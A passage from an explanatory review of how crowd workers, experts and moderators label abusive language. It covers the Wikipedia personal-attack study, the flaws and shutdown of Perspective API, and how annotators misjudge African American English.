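One cause was hand gestures, which the local experts could identify as signs of either allegiance to a gang or disrespect. The students were no more likely to see aggression when a picture contained a gesture, and gestures did not make them disagree with one another. Patton and colleagues conclude that adding more non-experts would probably not have revealed the problem.

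They suggest predicting which tweets experts and non-experts will label differently, and sending those to the experts. A simple model trained on 50 tweets predicted these disagreements with an F1 score of about 0.55, against 0.25 for a baseline that used only the overall rate of disagreement. (F1 combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of the cases it flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) This method can catch errors that non-experts make unanimously, but both groups must first label a sample. The model also needed people to record what each picture contained.

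Local knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Patton and colleagues note that missing a threat could lead to the death of someone the local experts knew, which may have made them more inclined to see aggression. The students may have been reluctant to apply a stereotype to young Black people. The two groups' labels for loss and substance use correlated at 0.84 and 0.78, so local knowledge seems to have mattered mainly for aggression.

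### A newspaper's moderators and a crowd

*RP-Mod & RP-Crowd* (Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues, 2021) compared crowd workers with professional moderators on 85,000 reader comments from the German newspaper *Rheinische Post*. The dataset included all 7,141 usable comments that the newspaper's moderators had blocked and a random sample of those they had published. Five crowd workers judged whether each comment was fit to publish, and agreement among them was low (alpha = 0.19).

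| Crowd workers who rejected the comment | Comments | Of these, blocked by moderators | Share of all blocked comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 28,833 | 4,634 (16%) | 65% |
| At least 2 | 11,193 | 2,808 (25%) | 39% |
| At least 3 (a majority) | 4,516 | 1,516 (34%) | 21% |
| At least 4 | 1,628 | 686 (42%) | 10% |
| All 5 | 419 | 211 (50%) | 3% |

The crowd was stricter than the moderators, as Assenmacher and colleagues say, if two rejections are enough to block a comment. By majority vote, however, the crowd rejected far fewer comments than the moderators did. The comparison also depends on the sample, which contains every suitable blocked comment but only some of the published ones. The majority rejected 3.9% of the published comments, so across everything the newspaper received it might have rejected more than the moderators.

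At every threshold, the two groups disagreed about which comments to block. Moderators had published half of the comments that all five workers rejected. Sending every comment with a split vote to a moderator would mean reviewing 28,414 comments, a third of the total. It would still miss 2,507 comments that the moderators had blocked, because no crowd worker objected to them.

The moderators' decisions are an uncertain standard too. Only one moderator screened each incoming comment, so there is no measure of how often two moderators would have agreed. Moderators also often knew which accounts to watch, while the crowd did not, so they could have had good reasons for a decision that the text alone did not justify.

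### Classifiers trained on each set of labels

Waseem also concluded that classifiers trained on expert labels outperform those trained on crowd labels. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) cites this result in support of expert annotation. The scores below are F1 scores, given here out of 100.

| | Activists' labels | Crowd's majority labels |
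|---|---|---|
| Always answering "neither" | 77.8 | 70.8 |
| Best set of features | 91.2 | 86.4 |
| Gain in points | 13.5 | 15.6 |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 61% | 53% |

Waseem scored each classifier against labels from its own source. The activists used "neither" more often, so a classifier that had learned nothing would score seven points higher on their labels. Training on the crowd's labels added more points to this baseline, but training on the activists' labels achieved a larger share of the possible gain. Waseem warns that classifiers using some features scored highly without ever identifying the rarer labels. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that expert labels train better classifiers. A fair test would score both classifiers on the same tweets against the same labels.

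The same reasoning applied to the German comments would favour the crowd. Assenmacher and colleagues' best classifier scored 0.914 on the crowd's majority labels but only 0.791 on the moderators' labels, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though they warn that the scores are not directly comparable. They also tested classifiers on labels from other sources, and the scores were generally higher on the crowd's labels. The crowd's labels seem easier to predict, perhaps because they mainly capture obvious abuse.

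### How workers reach their decisions

Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, studied which workers disagree with experts, and why. They used 140 tweets aimed at seven public figures who were likely to attract misogyny. Three of the researchers, including a specialist in anti-discrimination law, had labelled 50 of these tweets as hateful. Each of 109 American Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 15 tweets were hate speech, then judged another 15 using five categories of hate speech.

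In the yes-or-no round, workers flagged 50% of hateful tweets and 28% of harmless ones. In the round with named categories, these figures rose to 75% and 50%. The workers were much more willing to flag tweets but hardly better at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones. The yes-or-no round always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the change.

Workers also struggled to choose the right category. They made 38 judgements of only four tweets containing threats and violent abuse, recognising some kind of hate speech in 30 but choosing the right category in only 9. Trained annotators had similar trouble with the sexist posts in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*. According to *Explaining Matters* (2025), they did not fully agree on the category of any test post about threats of harm.

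In the first round, left-leaning workers matched the experts on 70.3% of tweets, right-leaning workers on 62.6% and centrists on 57.5%. These figures are hard to interpret because most of the tweets were harmless. A worker who flagged nothing would have matched the experts on about 64% of tweets, which was also the average worker's score. Left-leaning workers flagged 28.9% of tweets and right-leaning workers 41.5%, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from how readily each group flagged tweets.

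Workers' hostile sexism was only weakly related to how accurately they labelled misogyny. Those who scored higher on benevolent sexism, which includes the belief that women need protection, flagged more tweets (a correlation of 0.48) and agreed less with the experts (−0.47). The workers reported their own attitudes, and the correlations do not show that those attitudes caused the differences in labelling.

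Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other workers while they labelled tweets. All nine used Mechanical Turk mainly for the money, and several worried that a client would reject their work and refuse to pay. For that reason, most put the instructions ahead of their own views. Several looked for particular words, and all found it difficult to judge tweets without the surrounding conversation. One said their answers could change with their mood. Of these influences, only mood would reliably average out in a larger crowd.

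### What "expert" meant in each study

Vidgen and Derczynski complain that the term "expert" is loosely defined in this field. It can mean a computer scientist, a briefly trained undergraduate, a member of the group under attack or someone with a doctorate in the study of prejudice. The studies above differ almost as widely in whom they count as experts.

| Study | Experts | How the non-experts differed |
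|---|---|---|
| Waseem | Feminist and anti-racism activists | The crowd's majority flagged more: 26% of tweets against 15% |
| Hettiachchi and colleagues | Three of the researchers, one a legal scholar | In the yes-or-no round, workers missed half of the hateful tweets and flagged 28% of the harmless ones |
| Patton and colleagues | Two people who knew the local community | Trained students found much less aggression |
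| Assenmacher and colleagues | A newspaper's moderators | The crowd's majority rejected fewer comments in the sample, but two rejections as the threshold gave more |
| Barbarestani and colleagues | The three researchers | Crowd workers flagged slightly more: an average of 141 comments against 134 |

These experts were judging different things. The activists and researchers applied written criteria. The moderators decided what their newspaper would publish. The two Chicago experts received no definition of aggression, because Patton and colleagues wanted to learn from them what counted as aggressive in their community. Only the Chicago experts had been chosen for their knowledge of the people who wrote the tweets.

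Crowds can flag too few tweets or too many. The social work students flagged too few because recognising a threat took local knowledge they lacked. Waseem's crowd flagged too many by the activists' standard. A plausible reason is that they reacted to keywords, though Waseem did not test this. An expert who reviews only flagged tweets could correct those that were wrongly flagged but would never see the threats that the students missed.

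## Personal attacks on Wikipedia: one crowd predicting another

Crowd workers may label comments differently from experts and still be consistent with each other. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) tested this by measuring how well one group of crowd workers' labels predicted another's. The researchers, from the Wikimedia Foundation and Google's Jigsaw unit, used comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles and each other's work.

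Wikipedia's rules forbid personal attacks on these pages. An attack does not have to be hate speech, since "you suck" counts whatever group the recipient belongs to. The pages accumulated 63 million comments between 2004 and 2015, far more than anyone could check, so the team paid a crowd to label a small part and trained a classifier to label the rest.

### Ten judgements of every comment

Attacks are so rare on Wikipedia that a random sample contains few examples to learn from. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore added a second sample, made up of the five comments around each time Wikipedia had blocked a user for personal attacks.

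| Sample | Comments | Attacks, by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37,611 | 0.9% |
| Around blocked users | 78,126 | 16.9% |
| Both | 115,737 | 11.7% |

At these rates, about 13,200 of the roughly 13,500 attacks in the dataset come from the second sample. The labelled attacks are therefore mostly by people Wikipedia had already caught. In a blog post reproduced on downes.ca, the team acknowledged that it had studied only egregious attacks that were easy to identify.

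Workers on CrowdFlower, which Waseem also used, said whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. If it did, they also said whether it was aimed at the recipient, aimed at someone else, quoted from another person or of some other kind. The team had tried several versions of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. That is a sensible way to find a clear question, but the clearest question may not best capture what Wikipedia's editors experience as an attack.

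Before starting, each worker answered ten test questions whose answers the team had already decided. The team removed anyone who got fewer than 70% right, roughly the worst 2%. One in ten of the later tasks was also a test question. 4,053 people took part, and at least ten of them judged each comment. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, better than for the tweets about refugees but well below the 0.66 that Krippendorff recommends as a minimum.

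### The test with two groups

For the test, Wulczyn and colleagues took 8,000 comments, half from each sample, and had each one labelled 20 times.

1. For each comment, they randomly chose ten of the 20 labels and took the majority vote. This was the answer to be predicted.
2. From the other ten labels they drew between one and ten, and used the share of "attack" votes among them as the prediction.
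3. They compared predictions with answers across all 8,000 comments, then repeated the whole procedure 25 times with new random splits.

Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC). For a random pair of comments, one that the first group's majority called an attack and one that it did not, the AUC is the probability that the second group gave the attack a larger share of "attack" votes, with a tie counting as half. On a 100-point scale, guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. They also calculated the rank correlation between the two groups' vote shares, which is 1 when both groups ranked the comments in the same order.

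| Annotators making the prediction | AUC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.5 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 95.5 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 97.1 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 97.8 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 98.5 | 0.71 |

Increasing the number of annotators from one to three closed about three fifths of the gap between a single annotator's score and a perfect score, while increasing it from five to ten added only 1.4 points. Wulczyn and colleagues chose ten annotators per comment because more would have brought little improvement.

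### Why modest agreement was enough

The alpha of 0.45 looks low beside the AUC of 98.5, partly because the AUC is a more forgiving measure when attacks are rare. Suppose that 12% of comments are attacks, about the rate in the full dataset, and that each annotator independently flags 84% of the attacks and 7% of the other comments. A single annotator's AUC is then the average of the share of attacks flagged (84%) and the share of other comments left unflagged (93%), which is 88.5, as in the real test.

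Two such annotators would agree on 85% of comments but have a kappa of only 0.46, because most of their agreement is on harmless comments. The same behaviour therefore produces a mediocre kappa and a good AUC.

Pooling explains the rest. Three of these imaginary annotators would together reach an AUC of 98.8, because two or three of them are unlikely to wrongly flag the same harmless comment. The real groups of three reached 95.5, presumably because real annotators' errors are correlated and some comments are hard for everyone.

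Wong and Paritosh (*k-Rater Reliability*, 2022) argue that researchers who use pooled ratings should report the reliability of those pooled ratings as well as the agreement between individuals. To test the difference, they had two new groups of workers rate the similarity of word pairs. Reliability was 0.57 for single ratings and 0.94 for averages of 13 ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula, which also worked for the tweets about refugees, predicted this rise accurately. For an alpha of 0.45, the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.71 between the average ratings of two groups of three annotators, and about 0.89 for two groups of ten.

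Wulczyn and colleagues found a lower rank correlation between groups of ten, 0.71, probably because most comments received few or no "attack" votes. A rank correlation gives the order of these nearly harmless comments as much weight as the order of the serious ones, and whether one person in ten objects to a harmless comment is largely luck. Wong and Paritosh also warn that the formula has no established version for majority votes, so 0.89 is only a rough guide.

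### Mistakes that both groups make

Wulczyn and colleagues drew both groups from the same pool of workers, so the test measures whether another ten people like these would give the same answer. Suppose a comment contains a sneer that experienced Wikipedia editors recognise but that 80% of the workers take for politeness. Each group of ten would have a 97% chance of a majority for "not an attack". When both groups reach that majority, the test would count a successful prediction, even though both missed the attack.

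A random split also hides differences between kinds of worker, because each half contains a similar mixture. Rob (2017), a blogger, thought the level of agreement acceptable for such a task, but passed on a critic's observation that 65% of the annotators were men and that the crowd skewed towards non-native English speakers. Wulczyn and colleagues wrote that they knew little about their annotators, whose idea of a personal attack might differ from the Wikipedia community's.

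In *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics* (2020), Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh used the same labels but divided the workers by background, which was known for 2,190 of them. For each characteristic, they selected comments that at least six people from each of two groups had judged. They trained 20 classifiers on each group's labels and compared their scores. The table gives average F1 scores on labels from a balanced mixture of both groups.

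| Characteristic | Trained on the first group's labels | Trained on the second group's labels | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men: 0.829 | Women: 0.838 | No |
| First language | English: 0.816 | Other: 0.764 | Yes |
| Age | Under 30: 0.863 | Over 30: 0.883 | Yes |
| Education | High school or less: 0.873 | More than high school: 0.839 | Yes |

Al Kuwatly and colleagues conclude that workers whose first language was not English missed attacks that native speakers recognised. The results fit this explanation, since classifiers trained on native speakers' labels found more of the attacks, whichever set of labels they were tested against. They predicted the non-native speakers' labels better than classifiers trained on those labels did (0.818 against 0.786). If the two groups had simply applied different standards, each classifier should have done best on its own group's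 labels.

The same pattern appears for age and education, so the differences may reflect how readily or consistently each group flagged attacks more than they reflect conflicting values. The 20 classifiers for each group were trained on the same comments, so the significance tests are weak evidence that the differences would recur elsewhere. The data don't include race or political views, so nobody can use them to check whether either mattered.

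### Training on the share of votes

Most classifiers at the time learned from majority labels. Wulczyn and colleagues also tried training on the label distribution. If seven of ten annotators called a comment an attack, its label was 0.7 instead of 1. They compared the two approaches using four simple classifiers, which differed in type and in whether they analysed words or short strings of characters.

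| Classifier | AUC, majority labels | AUC, vote shares | Rank correlation, majority labels | Rank correlation, vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, words | 94.6 | 95.6 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression, characters | 96.2 | 96.2 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Neural network, words | 95.3 | 96.2 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Neural network, characters | 95.9 | 96.6 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Rank correlation measures how well a classifier predicts vote shares, so it is unsurprising that the half trained on vote shares did better on it. The AUC is more interesting because it measures how well a classifier predicts the majority label. Training on vote shares gave a higher AUC in all four comparisons, although the gain was only 0.06 points for logistic regression on characters.

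A likely reason is that a majority label discards how close the vote was. If 60% of the pool would call a comment an attack, ten people chosen at random will produce at least six "attack" votes only 63% of the time. The majority label often depends on who happened to be asked, and a classifier trained on it treats a narrow result as certain. The share of "attack" votes also varies from one group of ten to another, but it is usually near 0.6.

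This was early evidence that keeping disagreement can help even someone who only wants to know what the majority thinks. It comes from one dataset and one train-test split, and the gains in AUC are all below one point. Jigsaw later released a larger dataset with individual judgements from almost 9,000 people. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, the aim was to let developers predict how likely an individual is to find a comment toxic.

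### How many workers a classifier can replace

On the 8,000 comments with 20 labels each, the team's classifier had an AUC of 97.2 and a rank correlation of 0.66. It outperformed three workers on both measures, so Wulczyn and colleagues concluded that running it over all of Wikipedia was as good as having three people label every comment.

That number depends heavily on the method of comparison. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, re-analysed the data and found the classifier equivalent to 7.63 workers, or 4.24 before they adjusted its scores to behave like probabilities. They used a random sample of 2,000 comments and scored predictions against one randomly chosen annotator at a time instead of a majority of ten. The estimate is uncertain because extra workers improve the predictions so little at this point that a small change in the classifier's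 score changes the estimate a lot.

Resnick and colleagues argue that a majority is the wrong standard when people can reasonably differ. If 60% of people consider a comment an attack, a classifier that flags it agrees with 60% of people, but it would appear to be right almost 100% of the time if scored against the majority of a very large panel. Comparing the classifier with one person at a time counts the 40% who disagree. Resnick and colleagues add that the result is only meaningful if the annotators represent the population of interest.

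Matching several workers on these measures doesn't make a classifier reliable for individual comments. Wulczyn and colleagues set a threshold at which the number of false alarms equalled the number of misses. Judged by the crowd's labels, the classifier then found 63% of the attacks, and 63% of the comments it flagged were attacks. This is good enough to estimate how common attacks are, because the two kinds of error cancel out. They estimated that 3.1% of comments by unregistered users in 2015 were attacks, compared with 0.5% for registered users. But anyone who used the threshold to punish individual users would be wrong more than a third of the time, even if the crowd's labels were perfect.

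### From Wikipedia comments to Perspective API

Jigsaw's collaboration with Wikimedia led to Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017 that gives text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Websites and researchers send it comments automatically. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how newspapers and other sites used it. *El País* warned readers before they posted a comment that might break its rules, and a tool developed with *The New York Times* let moderators handle comments with similar scores in bulk. Jigsaw advised against leaving decisions entirely to the software because it would always make some mistakes.

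For the main toxicity score, at least ten crowd workers rated each training comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the surrounding conversation. Some of these comments came from Wikipedia and others from collections that Jigsaw did not publish.

Perspective became popular far beyond comment sections. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, report that it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. They reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 compared it with other systems, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion and 29 used it to filter training text for language models. The other 18 were critiques.

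Some of the faults they describe began with the labelling. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of the discussion. The instructions to workers, which Rieder and Skop quote, covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely" to drive someone away. A rude remark that nobody would leave over is therefore toxic under the instructions but not under the definition. Perfect agreement among the workers would not have corrected this, because they were answering a broader question than users of the service thought.

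Hartmann and colleagues also found no adequate record of who the annotators were. Jigsaw knew this could matter, since research listed on its own website found that annotators' identities affect how they label comments about identity. The Wikipedia labels came with enough information about the workers for Al Kuwatly and colleagues to compare groups of them. Outsiders could show that Perspective scored some groups' language, such as African American English, too harshly. But without similar information about its training labels, they couldn't tell whether the cause was the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments.

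Other faults arose after the labelling. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Rieder and Skop explain that identity words appeared more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones, so the classifier learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity. This can happen even if the crowd labels every comment correctly. Jigsaw tried to fix this by adding harmless Wikipedia article text containing the same words to the training data.

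The scores were also easy to misread. Jigsaw described them as the probability that a reader would find a comment toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw had adjusted them to an artificial collection in which half of the comments were toxic. A score of 0.8 therefore didn't mean that eight in ten readers would object. Researchers often chose their own threshold for turning the scores into yes-or-no labels, and they didn't always report it.

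### The same text with a different score

Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without telling its users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect using RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences, each split into two parts. Researchers give a language model the first part, the prompt, and check whether its continuation is toxic. Perspective had scored the collection before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues submitted the same text again in February 2023.

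They report a net fall of 49% in prompts labelled toxic, although their published counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The new scores may well have been better, because Jigsaw retrained the system partly to correct its weaknesses. But researchers compared new scores with old ones as if the same version of the system had produced both.

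This affected HELM, a public comparison that covered 37 language models at the time. HELM had scored each model when it was added, so the ranking mixed results from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the models' outputs in April 2023, about six months after HELM began. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed position. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place, although the model itself had not changed.

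A classifier predicted the scores and no crowd had judged these sentences, so none of this shows that crowd workers had changed their minds about the prompts or labelled them badly. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the text in a comparison at the same time and recording the date.

### Filtering and grading with one tool

Developers of language models used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, and researchers used it to test how toxic the finished models were. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this combination can hide Perspective's mistakes. If Perspective wrongly gives a friendly expression a high toxicity score, a developer who filters with it removes the expression from the training data, and the resulting model seldom uses it. Perspective then gives the model a better score for avoiding the expression.

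Researchers also used Perspective both to label the training data for new classifiers and to test them, so here too a classifier scores higher if it copies Perspective's errors. New human labels could reveal those errors, provided the annotators did not make them too.

Hartmann and colleagues did not measure how much damage these loops have caused. They base their argument on their literature review, which they acknowledge may give too little weight to cases where Perspective worked well. They also note that Jigsaw published more about its system than most commercial competitors did, so the long list of known faults is not evidence that Perspective was worse than its rivals.

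### The end of the service

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives three reasons: AI capabilities have evolved, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and Jigsaw's mission is changing. The announcement does not mention the quality of the crowd labels or suggest that Jigsaw is closing the service because pooling judgements had failed.

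Perspective's closure will make some research impossible to repeat, because nobody will be able to rescore old results alongside new ones. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its old models and annotation guidelines. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers will be able to compare later tools with it on those texts.

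## African American English: an error that many annotators share

Sap, Card and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English (AAE), "his ass" can mean "him". AAE is a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, common among African Americans, though many don't use it and some of its speakers are not Black. A reader who doesn't know the dialect may take the second sentence for an insult. If most annotators don't know it, they will tend to make the same mistake, and adding more annotators like them will not correct it.

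Suppose that 80% of the workers in a pool don't know AAE, and that 80% of these outsiders call a friendly tweet that uses such an expression offensive, compared with 10% of the workers who know the dialect. A randomly chosen worker then calls the tweet offensive 66% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1). The table gives the chance that the majority calls it offensive, for this pool and for one in which only half of the workers are outsiders.

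| Annotators per tweet | Wrong label, 80% outsiders | Wrong label, 50% outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 45% |
| 3 | 73% | 43% |
| 5 | 78% | 41% |
| 11 | 87% | 37% |
| 101 | Over 99% | 16% |

Both pools contain the same two kinds of people, but larger crowds make the first pool's labels less accurate and the second pool's more accurate. Larger crowds start to reduce accuracy when outsiders make up more than about 57% of the pool. This problem would be hard to detect from the votes, because a large crowd from the first pool would split about two to one, which could also happen with a tweet that really is borderline.

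Other communities have expressions that outsiders misread. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a widely used toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

### Dialect and labels in two Twitter datasets

Sap and colleagues looked for signs of this error in two large datasets that crowd workers had labelled. In the first, at least three workers labelled each of 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. In the second, five workers labelled each of about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

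Twitter accounts don't usually state the author's race, so the team estimated each tweet's dialect with a detector built by other researchers. They had trained it on census data and 60 million tweets with known locations to learn which words were typical of areas with different racial populations. The detector gives the probability that a tweet is in AAE or in "White-aligned" English.

In the first dataset, the probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" but at −0.06 with "hate speech". In the second, it correlated at 0.36 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful". Workers therefore seem to have treated AAE tweets mainly as rude, and much less often as hateful.

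Classifiers trained on these labels widened the gap. The one trained on the first dataset flagged as offensive 46% of the AAE tweets that workers had not labelled offensive, compared with 9% of White-aligned ones. For the label "abusive" in the second dataset, the figures were 26% and 4.5%. These were mistakes even by the workers' own standard. Yet the first classifier's overall accuracy was higher for AAE tweets (94%) than for White-aligned ones (88%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

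The team then applied both classifiers to other tweets. On average, the classifiers assigned AAE tweets about twice the probability of being offensive or abusive that they assigned White-aligned tweets. In another collection, users had reported their own race, so the comparison didn't depend on the dialect detector. The average probability there was about 1.5 times as high for tweets by Black users as for tweets by White users.

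### Other explanations for the gap

None of this proves that annotators misread AAE. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects and acknowledged that testing this would require a deep understanding of social norms.

The way researchers collected the tweets could also produce a correlation. The first dataset came from a Twitter search for terms from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate speech. Some of these terms are common in AAE, so the search brought in many AAE tweets that contained slurs or swearwords. The dictionary also included "yankees" and "bird", whose main meanings are harmless. If the White-aligned tweets were more often about baseball, even annotators who made no mistakes would have labelled a larger share of the AAE tweets offensive.

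Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, compared five Twitter datasets: these two (Davidson had helped create the first), Waseem and Hovy's original dataset, the one labelled by Waseem's activists, and a harassment dataset labelled by another research team. They trained a simple classifier on each and applied it to tweets by people who, according to the same dialect detector, mostly used Black-aligned or White-aligned language.

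| Who labelled the training data | Label predicted | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem's activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Another research team | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowd workers, first dataset | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Crowd workers, second dataset | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
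| Crowd workers, second dataset | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |

Davidson and colleagues suggest that activists may be prone to biases similar to those of academics and crowd workers. Their result is a reason not to assume that expert labels solve the problem, but it comes from the predictions of a classifier trained on the activists' labels, not from the activists' own judgements of AAE. A reclaimed spelling of the n-word, which many African Americans use harmlessly, appeared in only ten tweets across the activists' dataset and Waseem and Hovy's. The activists therefore had few chances to misjudge it, and the classifier must have relied on other words.

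The spam result also suggests that misread insults are only part of the explanation, because an annotator who mistakes a friendly expression for abuse would not normally label it spam. Differences in how the tweets were collected, or in how the classifier handles unfamiliar words, are more plausible causes.

To allow for differences in vocabulary, Davidson and colleagues repeated the test using only tweets that contained the reclaimed spelling, which was 15 times as common in the Black-aligned tweets. Most of the gaps shrank, and some reversed. The classifier trained on the first crowd dataset now labelled 58% of Black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 65% of White-aligned ones. With the second, the figures were 91% and 93%. Both classifiers labelled most tweets containing the word as hate speech, whoever wrote them, so the people who used it most were affected most. Other gaps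 persisted, including the one for sexism in the activists' dataset (4.0% against 2.6%).

The dialect detector is another weak point because it infers dialect from vocabulary, and some of the words it relies on may be the same ones that annotators consider abusive. Its AAE scores correlated at only 0.21 with authors' self-reported race, although this is partly because many African Americans don't tweet in AAE. The comparison by self-reported race does not rely on the detector and still shows a gap, though a smaller one. However, it cannot show whether Black and White authors were writing comparable tweets.

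### Telling annotators about the author

An experiment by Sap and colleagues gives more direct evidence about the annotators, because three separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers judged the same 1,351 tweets from the two crowd datasets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and the third also saw the author's likely race. Each tweet received five judgements per group. Workers could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no", and the table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

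| Information shown | Offensive to you? | Offensive to anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to think a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly changed whether they found it offensive themselves.

However, besides information about the author, the second and third groups received instructions stating that certain expressions, including the "-ass" suffix, are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of this labelling rule from the effect of the information about the author. About three quarters of the workers were White, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

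The experiment also had no answers from AAE speakers to serve as a standard. Some workers who changed their minds had probably corrected a mistake, but others may have excused a tweet that was abusive in any dialect. The experiment does show that many labels depended on information missing from the form, which extra votes would not have supplied.

### Racist beliefs and the judgement of racism

Annotators may also differ because of what they believe. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran two studies in which American annotators rated how offensive and how racist posts were on five-point scales.

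In the first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in AAE and five contained swearwords, with no overlap. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts. Each post received six ratings, two each from White conservatives, White liberals and Black annotators.

The participants also answered questions about seven attitudes. The scale for racist beliefs covered resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality. The other six attitudes were support for unrestricted offensive speech, belief that hate speech is harmful, traditionalism, belief that there is one correct way to use English, empathy and altruism. The table shows how some of these attitudes correlated with racism ratings in the first study.

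| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts | AAE posts |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (just short of significance) |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.47 | Not significant |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.53 | Not significant |

More conservative annotators and those with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist and AAE posts as more racist. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* mentions both results for racist beliefs together, as does the original abstract, but the two results differ greatly in strength. Racist beliefs account for about 33% of the variation between annotators in how racist they found the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% of the variation for the AAE posts. In the first study, no attitude was significantly related to how offensive annotators found the AAE posts.

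The links with AAE were somewhat clearer in the second study, whose posts could also contain swearwords and reclaimed slurs. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, and the difference in racism ratings was especially large for posts with the reclaimed spelling of the n-word. Racist beliefs were not significantly linked to either rating, though the link with offensiveness came close.

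White and Black annotators in the first study did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, although Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had expected them to. This result counts against simply treating White annotators as outsiders to the dialect and Black annotators as insiders. But race is only a rough guide to who knows the dialect, and these five posts avoided the vulgar expressions that are easiest to misread. The study did not measure annotators' familiarity with AAE, so it cannot rule out that familiarity affects their ratings.

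Annotators' beliefs cause a shared error only if the pool leans one way. White annotators gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.59 and Black annotators gave them 3.85, both well above the middle of the scale. Most crowds drawn from this sample would probably have recognised these posts as offensive, but a pool recruited mainly from people who scored high on racist beliefs might not have.

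### Small average differences can hide larger ones

*Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language* (Larimore, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) studied tweets about Black Americans, not tweets in AAE. Its 291 annotators, a mix of Mechanical Turk workers and students, rated the racial sentiment of 5,188 tweets from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive). White annotators' ratings averaged only about 0.07 points higher than those of non-White annotators.

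The difference was larger for some subjects. Larimore and colleagues used software to sort the tweets' vocabulary into 12 topics. For seven of these, the gap between the two groups depended on how prominent the topic was in a tweet. One tweet was about a meeting held after police had detained a Black man cleaning outside his home. White annotators gave it an average of 2.0, and the others 0.4. Another tweet, by a White person trying to fight white supremacy, received 0 from White annotators and 2 from the others.

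Larimore and colleagues chose these examples from the tweets with the most disagreement, so the gaps are not typical. But they show that a small average difference across the dataset does not rule out large differences on individual tweets, because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. The label of each tweet still depends on who was in the pool. The study also combined all non-White annotators into one group, so it cannot isolate the views of Black annotators.

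### Stereotypes before and after the vote

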